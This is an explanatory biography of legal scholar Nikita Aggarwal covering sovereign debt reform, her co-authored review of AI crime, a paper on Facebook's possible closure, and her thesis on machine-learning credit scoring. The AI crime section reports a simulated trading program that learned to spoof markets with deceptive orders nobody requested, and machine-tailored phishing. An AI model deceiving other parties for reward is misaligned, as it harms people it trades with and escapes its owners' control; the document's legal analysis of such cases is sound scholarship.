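# Nikita Aggarwal: Legal Career and Scholarship on Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Finance

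## Who is Nikita Aggarwal, and what did she do before academic research?

Nikita Aggarwal is a legal scholar at the University of Miami School of Law, where she teaches and researches technology law, consumer finance law and contract law. She was an associate professor in November 2025, according to the University of Miami's *Advancing scholarship and forging connections through the Law & Finance Workshop* (2025). Much of her writing is about how the law should respond to lenders who use new kinds of data and software to judge borrowers. Before taking up that subject, she practiced law for several years, working on government debt.

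She took a law degree at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) and began her career in London at the international law firm Clifford Chance. She then joined the legal department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the organisation in Washington that lends to governments in financial trouble. She next went to Oxford for a doctorate in law (DPhil), and was also a research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute's Digital Ethics Lab. She then held a fellowship at the Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and a research fellowship at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), before taking the post in Miami.

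The dates of her work at Clifford Chance and the IMF are not public. Her Internet Policy Review author page, *Nikita Aggarwal*, dates from her time as a doctoral student and mentions only practice "for several years in the US and UK". In July 2019 Clifford Chance published her article *Big Data and the Obsolescence of Consumer Credit Reports* (2019) and introduced her as a lawyer and researcher at Oxford, so she had left the IMF's staff by then. Her doctoral thesis is dated Hilary term 2023 (the first months of that year), and by 2024 she was in Miami.

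### Legal training and practice

Her biographies name her first degree differently. The University of Oxford's notice for a talk she gave, *The Norms of Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, lists an LLB (Hons), the Bachelor of Laws that English universities award to undergraduates. The University of Miami lists a B.A. in law. The European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), a research network, lists both, as "B.A. in law (LL.B., first class honours)". They are therefore almost certainly the same degree, and "B.A." is probably used to explain it to American readers, whose law schools teach graduates. She also qualified as a solicitor of England and Wales. Solicitors advise clients and prepare transactions and cases, while barristers, the other branch of the English profession, mostly argue in court.

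At Clifford Chance she was an associate, a grade below partner. She specialised in EU financial regulation, which covers banks, financial markets and the firms that trade in them, and in sovereign debt restructuring, the renegotiation of what a state owes.

She continued to work in both specialisms at the IMF. The University of Oxford says that as an IMF attorney she advised on changes to the euro area's financial-sector law and "worked extensively" on efforts to reform the law and policy on how states restructure their debts. The University of Miami describes the advisory work more broadly, as helping countries reform their financial and fiscal law (fiscal law covers taxation and public spending). She was still advising the IMF as a short-term expert when she joined the Miami faculty.

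### The creditor who refuses the deal

A company that cannot pay its debts can go to a bankruptcy court, which can impose a settlement on all its creditors. No such court exists for states, so a government has to negotiate. Lombardi (2015), in *Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, a presentation to the G24 group of developing countries, defined a restructuring as an exchange of outstanding debt, such as bonds or loans, for new debt or cash through a legal process. The state may postpone payments, perhaps at lower interest, reduce the debt itself, or do both.

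It is hard to get every creditor to sign. A creditor who refuses the exchange, known as a holdout, keeps the old bond and can sue for the whole sum, which the state is better able to pay because of the other creditors' concessions. The IMF (2014) reasoned that if holdouts can recover in full, other creditors grow less willing to consent, restructurings come late, and some countries may default unnecessarily. Distressed debt funds, or "vulture funds", buy a troubled state's bonds at a steep discount with the aim of suing for their face value, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Sovereign Debt Restructuring* (2014).

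The usual remedy is a collective action clause, a provision in the bond contract that lets a large majority of creditors accept new terms on behalf of all. Traditional clauses had a weakness because they required a separate vote in each bond issue, or series, and a state normally has many outstanding.

Suppose a state owes $10 billion, with $9 billion in a large bond series and $1 billion in a small one. It can afford to repay $6 billion, so it offers every bondholder 60 cents on the dollar, and each series must approve the offer by a 75 percent vote. A fund buys $300 million of the small series at 30 cents on the dollar, for $90 million. With 30 percent of that series, it can defeat the vote there even if every other creditor accepts. If the large series approves, its debt shrinks to $5.4 billion, but the small series stays at $1 billion, so the state still owes $6.4 billion. If the fund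 then sues and collects its full $300 million, it has more than tripled its money. The holders of the large series have given up $3.6 billion, and they might well have refused too if they had foreseen this.

If the state instead counts all the votes together, the fund holds 3 percent of the total, and the holders of the other 97 percent can bind it. To block the deal, the fund would need more than $2.5 billion of bonds, which would cost over $750 million even if its buying did not drive up the price. A blocking stake in the small series cost about a tenth of that.

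This single count across all the bonds, which lawyers call single-limb voting, was the main novelty in the reform that the IMF's Executive Board endorsed in October 2014. According to the IMF (2014) account of its discussion, the Board favoured a threshold of 75 percent of the outstanding principal of all affected series. It also wanted a state that uses the single vote to offer every affected bondholder the same new instrument or menu of instruments, so that a majority could not vote itself better terms than the minority.

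Directors supported a clause offering a choice of several voting procedures, rather than making the single vote compulsory. The options included the old series-by-series vote and a "two-limb" vote, which counts support both within each series and across all of them. They thought the existing requirement for euro-area governments, which allows either of those two, was adequate because most of these governments' bonds fall under domestic law. A state can change its own law after issuing bonds, which is one reason holdouts have preferred to sue on bonds under foreign law, usually that of the United States or the United Kingdom.

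The second part of the reform dealt with the *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on an equal footing"), which many sovereign bonds contain. The IMF interprets it to mean only that the bonds rank equally in law. In litigation against Argentina, New York courts interpreted it as a duty to pay creditors in proportion to what they were owed, so Argentina could not pay those who had accepted its restructuring unless it also paid the holdouts. Such a ruling would let the fund in the example stop payments on the $5.4 billion of restructured bonds until it was paid its $300 million. The IMF supported new wording that rules out the courts' interpretation.

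Even the IMF's lawyers were unsure how far the Argentine rulings reached. In the IMF's *Transcript of a Conference Call on Addressing Collective Action Problems* (2014), Sean Hagan, then its General Counsel, told reporters that the appeal court's interpretation of the clause looked broad, but that other passages of the decision tied the breach to Argentina's course of conduct. Few other states would be at risk if that meant special legislation against holdouts, such as Argentina's "Lock Law", but many would be if it meant a long failure to pay holdouts. Hagan thought the uncertainty itself was harmful because it could encourage more creditors to hold out and make cooperative creditors worry that a court would interrupt their payments.

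Hagan argued that a clause of this kind moves legal leverage from individual creditors to creditors as a group, rather than simply helping debtors at the expense of lenders. He pointed out that the International Capital Market Association, a trade body for the bond market, had accepted the single vote. Later evidence on prices fits his account. The IMF's *Fourth Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2019) found no observable effect of the new clauses on bond prices, so investors do not seem to have demanded extra interest for accepting them.

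The more serious limitation is that a contractual reform applies only to new contracts. A treaty could in principle have covered old bonds too, but IMF members had not given enough support to one discussed about a decade earlier. Hagan told reporters that almost 40 percent of the outstanding debt under New York law would not mature for more than ten years, and that nobody in the market was keen to swap it early. In 2019 the IMF found that still only about 39 percent of the outstanding stock had the stronger collective action clauses. In *A Stocktaking of The Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025), the IMF reported further progress in the contracts but also remaining gaps.

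Aggarwal's own contribution to the reform is hard to establish. Her biographies link her to initiatives to reform the framework, but not to any particular clause or paper. Her dates at the IMF are not public, so she may not have been there in 2014. The reform shows what kind of legal problem the department was working on, but the available evidence doesn't show that she devised the solution. The University of Miami's *Associate law professor publishes article on consumer financial regulation* (2025) lists the *Capital Markets Law Journal* among the journals that have published or accepted her work, but gives neither the article's title nor its year, and the article may have nothing to do with sovereign debt.

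### From the debts of states to the debts of households

At Oxford she turned to consumer credit, where the borrower is an individual and the lender's main difficulty is deciding whether to lend. Lenders usually use credit scoring, which converts what they know about an applicant into a number representing the likelihood of repayment. They use this number to accept or refuse the application and often to set the price of the loan. Conventional scores rely mainly on the applicant's record of borrowing and repaying, which credit reference agencies gather from many lenders.

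As Aggarwal explained in her 2019 article, borrowers usually know more than lenders about whether they are likely to repay, and sharing these records narrows that gap. The gap causes two problems. If a lender cannot tell good risks from bad and charges everyone the same, its offer appeals most to bad risks (adverse selection). A borrower whose conduct the lender cannot observe may also take less care to repay after receiving the money (moral hazard). But shared records are of little use for people who have hardly borrowed before. In her doctoral thesis, *When All Data Is Credit Data*, Aggarwal (2023) uses the industry's term "credit invisible" for people whom lenders exclude because they lack a borrowing history.

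Alternative data is information from outside the borrowing and repayment record that a lender uses to judge an applicant, such as phone use or social behaviour. It appeals to lenders because a person with no credit history may still have years of phone records. The thesis includes an example from LenddoEFL, a company that has used social and behavioural data to score applicants outside the UK.

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. For credit scoring, the examples are past loans. Developers supply data on each borrower and whether the loan was repaid, and the program adjusts its model until the predictions fit those outcomes reasonably well. The lender then runs the model on new applicants. Aggarwal's thesis reproduces a patent from the telecoms company Telefónica for a method of this sort that learns from loan outcomes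 and telecom data. Such models may pick up patterns that no analyst would have thought to look for, but they can predict poorly when new applicants differ from the borrowers they learned from.

In her slides for a talk in Luxembourg, *Algorithmic Credit Scoring and the Regulation of Consumer Credit Markets*, Aggarwal (2019) defined algorithmic credit scoring as the assessment of creditworthiness using alternative data and machine learning. In her thesis, she calls the same practice alternative credit scoring. A lender can also use either without the other, by applying machine learning to ordinary credit records or by having a clerk look through an applicant's phone bills.

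Fintech, short for financial technology, means new, data-driven technology in financial services, from payment apps to online lending. The word also refers to the companies that sell it, such as Zopa, a British online lender whose loan pre-approval page appears in the thesis. Fintech firms use scoring models for more than predicting default. For example, a 2018 patent from the Swedish payments company Klarna, also in the thesis, covers a model that predicts which payment option a shopper will prefer.

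## What did she work on at Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab?

Aggarwal was a research associate at the Digital Ethics Lab, part of the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies the internet's effects on society. While writing her doctorate on consumer credit, she co-wrote two papers with researchers at the institute, one about crimes that involve AI and the other about what would happen if Facebook closed.

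The Oxford Internet Institute launched the lab in May 2017 to study the ethical problems that digital technology creates and to offer advice on them (Oxford Internet Institute, 2017). Its remit ranged from privacy and social media to robotics and conflict between states online. Luciano Floridi, then Oxford's Professor of Philosophy and Ethics of Information, directed the lab until June 2021, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi*. He left Oxford in 2023 to found a similar centre at Yale. His deputy was Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI and of cyber conflict, according to Cyber Security Oxford's *Mariarosaria Taddeo*. She is now Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at the institute.

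Aggarwal's doctorate was in the Faculty of Law, where a conference biography lists her as a part-time candidate, so the lab was a second affiliation. Neither paper includes a breakdown of who wrote which part, so it would be wrong to credit the arguments to her alone.

### Searching for AI crime

*Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), by Thomas King (lead author), Aggarwal, Taddeo and Floridi, reviewed the academic literature on using AI to commit offences. They defined AI crime as a criminal act in which an AI system plays an essential part, and relied on English law to determine what is criminal. They used a 1955 definition of AI, which covers any machine whose behaviour would be called intelligent in a human. A system can meet that definition without thinking or intending anything, which causes most of the legal problems discussed later in the paper.

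Their evidence that AI crime was possible came from two experiments. In one, researchers used machine learning to tailor messages to individual social media users and persuade them to click a link, as a fraudster might. In the other, a trading program in a simulated market learned to deceive other traders.

In October 2017, the authors searched the databases Google Scholar, PhilPapers, Scopus, SSRN and Web of Science. A general search for AI and crime mostly turned up work on how police could use AI, so they searched separately for each crime area in *Archbold*, the standard reference book for criminal lawyers in England. They kept material on acts that were plausible with existing technology, involved AI as an essential factor, and were crimes under domestic law, which ruled out war crimes.

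Five areas yielded results:

- **Commerce, financial markets and insolvency.** The concerns were market manipulation and price fixing. Pricing programs that instantly match each other's cuts may leave no seller with a reason to cut prices, even if nobody designed them to collude.
- **Harmful or dangerous drugs.** Researchers worried about smuggling with unmanned vehicles and about automated advertising.
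- **Offences against the person.** This literature dealt only with harassment, including by fake video, and with torture by automated interrogators. The discussion of interrogation came from a single paper.
- **Sexual offences.** Some writers feared that sex robots would encourage real offences. King and colleagues found the evidence too uncertain to say whether they would increase such offences, reduce them or have no effect.
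- **Theft and fraud, and forgery and personation.** Most of this work concerned programs that gather personal data or imitate a person, for example by copying a voice.

The search found nothing significant in nine areas of crime: money laundering, conspiracy, criminal damage, driving offences, weapons offences, crimes against the state, and offences against public order, public morals and the administration of justice. These gaps reflect academics' interests more than a lack of opportunities for criminals. Aggarwal and her co-authors thought homicide and terrorism needed attention, given weaponised drones and self-driving cars. Their search terms also required the word "ethics", which probably excluded some technical work.

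Even the five productive areas drew on little literature. The authors took the first 50 results from Google Scholar, however many there were. In four of the five areas, the other four databases together supplied fewer than ten articles per area.

### Four threats

King and colleagues identified four threats that apply across the crime areas. *Emergence* is the risk that a system, once in use, behaves in more sophisticated ways than its design would suggest, perhaps by coordinating with other systems. *Liability* is the risk that no one can be held responsible under existing criminal law, so that the law no longer deters offenders or compensates victims.

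*Monitoring* covers the difficulties investigators may have in tracing an autonomous system back to a person, keeping up with its speed, and detecting a scheme that spans two systems when they watch only one. A regulator looking only at share prices would not see the false rumours on social media that were moving them. *Psychology* refers to AI influencing people's minds, either by manipulating those who trust it or by making an offence seem normal. The authors considered the second effect speculative.

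### The trading program that learned to deceive

The simulated market shows why liability is a hard question. Its designers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward. While exploring, the program placed orders that it did not execute, which gave other traders a false picture of demand. Nobody had asked the program to use this tactic, known as spoofing, but it kept doing so because the tactic was profitable.

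Suppose a firm runs such a program in a real market, telling it only to make money, and the program places deceptive orders. A criminal conviction normally requires a voluntary criminal act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), such as intention or knowledge. For market manipulation, that state of mind is an intention to deceive. The program has no intentions, and the firm intended only to trade at a profit. Other traders have lost money to what would be a crime if a person had done it deliberately, but a prosecutor cannot show that anyone had the required intention.

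This is worse than the case in which a person deliberately uses a machine to commit a crime, where a court can at least combine the person's guilty mind with the machine's act. Requiring only knowledge instead of intention would not necessarily help, because the firm may not have been able to predict what its program would learn. King and colleagues also cited a warning that such a rule rewards ignorance, because the less people find out about what their system is doing, the more easily they can deny liability.

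The authors took four possible models of liability from earlier legal scholarship.

Under *direct liability*, the court treats the AI system itself as the offender. Supporters point out that the law already attributes employees' states of mind to a company. Unlike a company, however, an AI system is not a legal person and cannot contest a verdict. Convicting it might also let the people behind it escape liability, which would weaken the deterrent.

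Under *perpetration by another*, a court treats the system as a tool and convicts whoever used it to commit the offence. This works well when somebody meant harm, and one proposal would make intention easier to prove by requiring designers to build systems that refuse criminal orders unless the user explicitly overrides the refusal. This approach doesn't cover the trading program, because nobody gave it a criminal order.

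*Command responsibility* comes from military law. An officer is liable for crimes that he or she knew or should have known about and did not take reasonable steps to prevent. The model needs a chain of command, which a police force has but the makers and users of a commercial program often lack. Critics also doubted that the model would still work as software and the relationships between people and machines grew more complex.

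The remaining model holds developers or users liable for the *natural and probable consequences* of their conduct if they were reckless or negligent. This model fits the trading program best. If the firm's tests had shown the program repeatedly placing and withdrawing orders, running it anyway would look reckless. If the tests had shown nothing, the prosecutor would have to argue that a careful firm would have tested more. It is hard to say how much testing is enough, and King and colleagues stressed that the law needed a suitable definition of negligence here. It may also be unclear which programmer was responsible, or whether the behaviour came from the original code or from what the system learned afterwards.

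Legislators could instead drop the requirement of fault, as they have for some defective products. The objection is that criminal punishment expresses blame, which is hard to justify when someone was not at fault. A compromise that only lowers the threshold for fault could produce a sentence too light for the victim and too harsh for the defendant.

Some of the technical remedies are meant to prevent the act. Developers could build legal rules into a system so that it cannot carry out a forbidden plan. However, people could not challenge a line of code in court the way they can challenge the application of a law. Regulators could also run new trading programs in a simulated market before licensing them. Markets are too chaotic for specific predictions, but a simulation could reveal that a kind of behaviour is possible, which would have been useful in the spoofing case. The test would also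 help to establish negligence, since a firm that had seen the results could hardly plead ignorance.

In *Asking "Whodunnit?" in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2019) drew a firmer conclusion than the review had. He wrote that legal responsibility must stay with the humans who design, develop and deploy the technology, but admitted that it was unclear where their liability begins and ends.

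The paper's account of what AI can do is now mainly of historical interest. Its authors knew of emergent market manipulation only from simulations and had no real-world evidence of AI-driven social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). They doubted that a program could deceive someone over a long period, because conversational AI was so limited, and expected criminals to take over the conversation themselves. Large language models have since removed that limitation, and developers now give AI agents long tasks with little supervision. The legal question is still much more relevant, because it concerns a system doing something its owner did not ask for, however capable the system is.

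### If Facebook closed

In August 2020, Aggarwal and Carl Öhman, a doctoral candidate at the lab, published *What if Facebook goes down?*, about what would happen to a platform's users and their data if it closed (Öhman and Aggarwal, 2020). Facebook then had 2.6 billion monthly users and was highly profitable, and they thought its closure unlikely for the foreseeable future. Their main scenario was that the company (now called Meta) would survive but shut the Facebook platform after privacy regulation and changing habits had driven away advertisers and users. They treated insolvency as a more extreme possibility.

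Their scenario could occur while some people still used Facebook. The social network Friendster lost users rapidly in North America while it was growing in South East Asia. Facebook could likewise become unprofitable in rich countries while people in poorer ones still relied on it, and the company might have little commercial reason to keep it open for them.

The authors identified four groups that a closure could harm. They left out shareholders, employees and creditors, whose interests would be much the same in the collapse of any large company.

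The first group was communities that depend on the platform. In Laos, where Google had not properly indexed the national language, Facebook was effectively the web. People there could lose their main source of news and a way to talk to friends, and the loss would affect neighbours who had never used Facebook.

Existing users could lose photographs and conversations if Facebook deleted its data. If it kept the data, they could lose track of how the company used it. The authors imagined a woman who joins Instagram in 2030, years after Facebook has closed. The company still profiles her from her old Facebook data, which she might well assume no longer exists.

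Among non-users, the authors were most concerned about the dead, who will account for hundreds of millions of profiles within a few decades. A buyer could use a dead person's data to damage that person's reputation or learn about living relatives. Future generations could also lose what the authors called the largest archive of human behaviour in history.

### What European law would leave uncovered

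The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sets rules for processing personal data and counts deletion as processing. Öhman and Aggarwal therefore thought that Facebook would probably have to notify users and get their consent before erasing all their data. If it kept the data to run its other services, it probably would not need new consent.

Users could ask for their data back, but Facebook's download left out conversations and photographs that other people had uploaded. The company had also mixed data across its services and reused them many times, so probably no one could find and return everything about one person. The law also protects individuals much better than groups, especially groups that exist only because an algorithm has sorted people together, such as Welsh dog owners of a certain age who exercise regularly.

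Insolvency would expose dead users the most. An administrator selling the company's assets would need living users' informed consent to transfer their data, but the GDPR does not cover the dead. Member states may add their own protection, and Denmark, Spain and Italy had done so. In other member states, the administrator could sell dead users' data without asking the next of kin, although the authors noted that human rights law and the law of confidence might still offer some protection. Nobody would have to keep the archive together, and its historical value might count for little in a sale. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica failed, the highest bid for its business and intellectual property was £1.

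Öhman and Aggarwal made four recommendations, which they presented as a starting point for debate:

- **Regulate "systemically important technological institutions".** A regulator could make a failing platform continue its essential services or transfer them to another provider.
- **Give users more control over their data.** Companies could keep the data of different services apart, or hold data in a trust and owe users a duty to act in their interests. The authors conceded that separating data could make personalised services worse.
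- **Protect the data of the dead.** More countries could follow Denmark. Until they did, Facebook could promise in its terms of service not to sell dead users' data against their interests.
- **Preserve the archive.** Platforms could accept a digital version of UNESCO's World Heritage status. This would not settle who could see the archive, and historians' interests would sometimes conflict with users' privacy.

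### Is a platform like a bank?

The proposal for regulating platforms borrowed from banking. Since the 2008 financial crisis, banks whose failure would damage the wider financial system have had to plan for that failure, and the authorities have had powers to wind them down in an orderly way. In a statement that the university published with the paper (Oxford Internet Institute, *Demise of Big Tech platforms like Facebook would pose serious risks*, 2020), Aggarwal argued that the Covid-19 crisis had highlighted platforms' systemic importance, because people relied on them for public health advice and for keeping in touch. She saw this as a compelling reason to regulate them to minimise disruption to essential services.

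The Guardian discussed the paper under a headline about whether Facebook and other giants were too big to fail, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *'What if Facebook goes down?' ask Nikita Aggarwal and Carl Ohman*. The National reported the warning in similar terms in *Facebook and rivals could be 'too big to fail'*.

The free-market Adam Smith Institute responded scornfully in *That really, really, strong desire to regulate Facebook no matter what*. It objected that a bank is too big to fail when its collapse would bring down the rest of the system, whereas Google, Apple and the web would survive without Facebook. It added that a platform most users have abandoned is not worth saving.

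The point about abandoned platforms does not address the argument from Friendster, since a service can lose most of its profitable users and remain essential to others. The objection about banks is stronger, because one bank's failure can ruin another when banks owe each other money, and Öhman and Aggarwal did not describe any similar chain between platforms. The harm they described is closer to the loss of a water or electricity supply, and they also drew on the regulation of utilities, though they admitted that both analogies had limits. They were proposing an orderly closure or transfer of services, so "too big to fail" wrongly suggests that they wanted governments to rescue the company.

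Other scholars had similar ideas. On the day the paper appeared, Bohn, Friederici and Gümüsay (2020) cited it in *Too big to fail us?* and called for a platform version of Basel III, the international rules that make important banks hold extra capital. Instead of holding extra capital, platforms would have to be more transparent, for example by disclosing their algorithms. A later article in the Texas Law Review, *Systemically Important Technology*, proposed a US council to oversee technology companies on the model of financial regulation.

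Aggarwal discussed both papers in September 2020 on John Danaher's podcast, *Philosophical Disquisitions*. The AI crime review had cited Danaher's work on robots and criminal law. According to Danaher's *Consumer Credit, Big Tech and AI Crime* (2020), they talked about what to do if Facebook fails, the forms AI crime takes and how to address it. They also discussed risk and bias in algorithmic credit scoring, the subject of her doctorate.

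## What did her Oxford doctorate argue about machine learning in lending?

Aggarwal argued that machine learning can help lenders find poorer people who would repay a loan, but that this would do little to reduce poverty and could leave some borrowers worse off. Borrowers have to repay their loans, and a lender that knows more about them can use that knowledge to charge them more. She made this argument in *When All Data Is Credit Data*, the thesis she submitted to the Faculty of Law in Hilary term 2023 as a member of Brasenose College.

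Aggarwal took the title from Doug Merrill, chief executive of the American scoring company Zest AI. In 2012 Merrill described building a credit score from thousands of data points, reasoning that "all data is credit data". He wanted to find people who narrowly failed to qualify for a subprime credit card (one for borrowers with poor records) but were much safer than the usual customers of payday lenders, which make small loans at very high rates. Zest could then offer them an interest rate below 700 percent a year.

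In her acknowledgments, Aggarwal thanks Hugh Collins, who encouraged her to begin, and her advisers John Armour, Horst Eidenmüller and Thomas Melham. Melham is a computer scientist, and Oxford's record of the thesis lists one contributor from the computer science department and two from law. She also thanks Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Dan Awrey, Bettina Lange, Orla Lynskey and William Magnuson for examining the thesis "at various stages". Oxford also assesses doctoral students before the final examination, so the list probably includes examiners from those earlier assessments.

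### From disclosure to limits on data

Aggarwal's early writing was fairly relaxed about regulation. In a 2018 post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, she called algorithmic credit scoring a "double-edged sword". It could give people with little borrowing history access to mainstream credit, and a lender that could observe relevant traits directly would have less reason to use sex or race as a rough guide to risk. But a model trained mostly on white borrowers might treat others unfairly, and a lender could target people with bad offers when they were most vulnerable.

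She thought Britain's broad principles, such as the duty to treat customers fairly, gave regulators enough flexibility to respond. She wanted firms to check their data and keep testing their models, and suggested that regulators use machine learning themselves, for instance to study how consumers react to advertising. She also warned against reading data protection law too strictly. Its purpose limitation principle stops firms from reusing data in ways incompatible with the reason they collected it, and algorithmic credit scoring depends largely on reused data.

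In her July 2019 article on credit reports, Aggarwal argued for more disclosure. People can guess that paying debts on time helps their score, but she pointed out that they can hardly guess how their activity on Facebook or Uber affects it. She proposed that credit reports show the main kinds of alternative data and how much weight lenders give them. A more radical option was to replace the reports with a shared ledger that both lenders and consumers could read and update in real time.

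By 2021 she had lost much of this confidence in disclosure. In *The Norms of Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, published in the Cambridge Law Journal, she welcomed the recent addition of phone and utility payments to British credit reports but thought that better information alone could not protect consumers.

### Three norms

The article starts from two sets of British rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer credit, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness before they lend. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Aggarwal derived three norms, or underlying goals, from these rules.

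Allocative efficiency means that capital goes to its most valuable uses, which in this market means lending to borrowers who are willing and able to repay on time. Distributional fairness concerns inequality of outcomes, especially when it results from unequal opportunities. She based this idea of fairness on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, and it gives special weight to people who are poor, ill, old or badly educated.

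Privacy as autonomy is broader than secrecy. Other people use data to form a picture of someone, and that picture affects the person's opportunities. Autonomy therefore requires some control over how others use the data, even when it is already public.

The rules on creditworthiness serve both efficiency and fairness because they cover two risks. Credit risk is the risk that the lender loses money, and affordability risk is the risk that the borrower cannot repay without serious hardship. The lender's interest does not guarantee affordable lending, because someone may pay every instalment on time by falling behind on the rent, and a lender can profit from a large group of loans even if some of them ruin the borrower.

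More accurate scoring can improve both efficiency and fairness by letting a reliable borrower without a credit history get a loan. But it can also bring the two into conflict. When lenders know little about borrowers, some risky borrowers pay less than their risk would justify, and accurate scoring removes this hidden insurance. Efficiency can also suffer if lenders put effort into exploiting customers' mistakes, which transfers money without producing anything.

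Aggarwal found the conflict with privacy harder to resolve. Data from a fitness tracker might help someone get a loan, but people who know that lenders may look at everything they do are less free to act as they like. She accepted that a loan can increase a person's autonomy, but thought the long-term harm of constant surveillance mattered more. Much of her argument rests on that judgement, which would be hard to test because the borrower gets the loan now, while the loss of privacy builds up slowly and partly affects other people.

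### The data protection gap

Aggarwal argued that existing law did too little to control how lenders used personal data, a problem she called the "data protection gap". The law relied heavily on individuals to protect themselves by refusing consent or asking for their records. But people rarely read the terms and cannot foresee what a lender might infer. Mouse movements, for example, can indicate how likely a person is to develop Alzheimer's disease. One person's data can also reveal things about friends who never agreed to share anything.

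The law also relied on firms to judge their own conduct. Before processing data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, a firm must carry out a data protection impact assessment, setting out the risks and how it will reduce them. Lenders do not publish these assessments. The authorities had issued special guidance for surveillance cameras and smart electricity grids but none for consumer credit, and the ICO appeared to have taken no action against lenders over algorithmic credit scoring. The FCA's rules did not fill the gap because they apply when a lender assesses an applicant, after developers have used other people's data to build the model.

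She proposed four main reforms:

- The FCA should help to enforce data protection law at lenders, in collaboration with the ICO. It knew the firms better and could impose larger fines, although she recognised that it might also become too close to them.
- The two regulators should issue joint guidance that makes impact assessments compulsory for algorithmic credit scoring and explains how to reconcile credit rules with data protection duties.
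- Lenders should have to prove, before they use personal data and for as long as they use it, that it makes a "sufficiently significant" improvement to the accuracy of their assessments.
- The FCA should ban some kinds of data from credit scoring, including data on relationships, fitness and social media. It should also require protective techniques such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that results reveal little about any one person.

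The ban responds to a problem with the burden of proof. Alternative data improves predictions most for people without a credit history, who are more likely to be poor. If accuracy were the only test, lenders could justify looking further into poor people's lives than into rich people's. Aggarwal admitted that a ban would prevent some of these borrowers from getting a loan in the short term. It would also be easy to evade, since lenders can infer intimate details from data that looks harmless, such as a person's location combined with the weather.

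### What better predictions can do for the poor

Aggarwal then turned from privacy to distribution, meaning who ends up richer or poorer. She traced the hopes for algorithmic credit scoring to the 1970s, when British governments began to encourage borrowing, partly as a substitute for welfare spending. Household debt rose from about 30 percent of GDP in 1970 to almost 100 percent in 2008. Lenders' demand for better scoring also helped develop the technology, and she attributed a significant part of AI's progress in the late twentieth century to work on credit scoring.

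She thought the promise of wider access was credible, but that credit could do only so much for poor households. An affordable loan helps a household with consumption smoothing, borrowing in a bad month and repaying in a better one, while an unaffordable loan makes it poorer. Even an affordable loan makes the household richer only if it pays for something that earns more than the loan costs, which small, short-term loans rarely do.

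The promise also depends on how lenders use what they learn. Aggarwal distinguished *price differentiation*, which charges borrowers according to what they cost the lender, mainly their risk of default, from *price discrimination*, which charges them according to what they are willing to pay. Borrowers may be willing to pay more because they really need the loan or because they misjudge what it will cost.

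An example, with figures that are not from the thesis, shows the difference. A lender makes one-year loans of £1,000, each of which costs it £50 in funding and administration, and borrowers who default repay nothing. To break even, it has to charge £105 to borrowers with a 5 percent chance of default and £167 to those with a 10 percent chance, which is price differentiation.

Suppose two borrowers both have a 5 percent chance of default. One compares offers and will pay no more than £120. The other has an urgent medical bill and will pay £250. If the lender can use its data to tell them apart, it can charge the second borrower £130 more for the same risk, which is called price discrimination.

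Pricing by risk can hurt poorer people too. If the lender could not tell the 5 percent group from an equally large 10 percent group, it would have to charge everyone about £135. With better data, each safer borrower pays £30 less and each riskier one pays £32 more. Riskier borrowers tend to have lower incomes, so Aggarwal expected this to increase inequality to a limited extent. She concluded that credit markets can be fairer when lenders remain somewhat ignorant of borrowers' risk.

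### Jacinda, Volodymyr and Boris

Aggarwal illustrated the argument with three imaginary people who have little or no credit history. Each could approach Lender A, a high-street bank that uses conventional scoring, or Lender B, an online lender that also looks at rent payments and bank transactions.

In an example from the thesis, Jacinda is a new investment analyst in London who earns £100,000 a year. Lender A offers her a credit card at 30 percent a year with a £1,000 limit. Lender B sees her payment record and offers 25 percent and £1,500. If she owed £1,000 for a year, the lower rate would save her about £50 (a sum not in the thesis). But the same data might show that she is behind on her rent and spends heavily on restaurants and holidays, in which case Lender B would offer worse terms than Lender A.

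Volodymyr, a recent immigrant, has a steady income of £15,000 a year and some casual delivery work. When he runs short, he takes out payday loans and sometimes borrows from illegal lenders. Lender A rejects him immediately, while Lender B offers him a card at 30 percent with a £500 limit. Borrowing £500 for a month on that card would cost about £11. A payday lender charging 0.8 percent a day, the most the FCA has allowed since 2015, would charge about £120. Neither calculation is in the thesis. He too could lose if his data counted against him, because he would have to go back to the expensive lenders.

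Boris is unemployed and has a criminal record. No legitimate lender will accept him, so he borrows from a loan shark, cannot repay, and suffers threats and abuse. Better scoring cannot help him because he has no income to repay a loan with. Aggarwal thought credit was the wrong way to meet his needs.

Volodymyr's card reduces inequality, whereas Jacinda's may increase it by helping someone who is already well off. A reader who cares only about how poor people live, rather than the gap between rich and poor, would have no objection to Jacinda's card, since it takes nothing from Volodymyr. Aggarwal does not try to settle whether governments should pursue such goals.

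### Who gained in practice?

The evidence that machine learning predicts default better is fairly good. Aggarwal cited *Rise of the Machines* (2021), in which Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams found that automated decisions on American car loans produced 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than human decisions. Because the study compared computers with people, it cannot show how much new data adds to an ordinary credit score. A British study by Bono and colleagues, which is closer to her question, found machine learning more accurate than conventional models, specifically for people with little credit history.

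Some of her figures on access came from the credit reference agency Experian, which reported that alternative data had cut the number of "credit invisible" people in the UK by 750,000, or about 13 percent, between 2018 and 2022. Experian Boost lets people add favourable payment records to their files, and 34 percent of its American users who previously could not be scored became scorable. Experian sells these services, and being scorable does not mean getting a cheap or affordable loan.

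Studies of American mortgages gave mixed results on fairness. Her 2019 Luxembourg slides summarised research by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, who found that algorithmic lending eliminated discrimination in approvals but only reduced it in prices. Andreas Fuster and colleagues simulated machine learning decisions on past loans in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022). They estimated that Black and Hispanic borrowers would receive more loans but would also be more likely to face higher interest rates.

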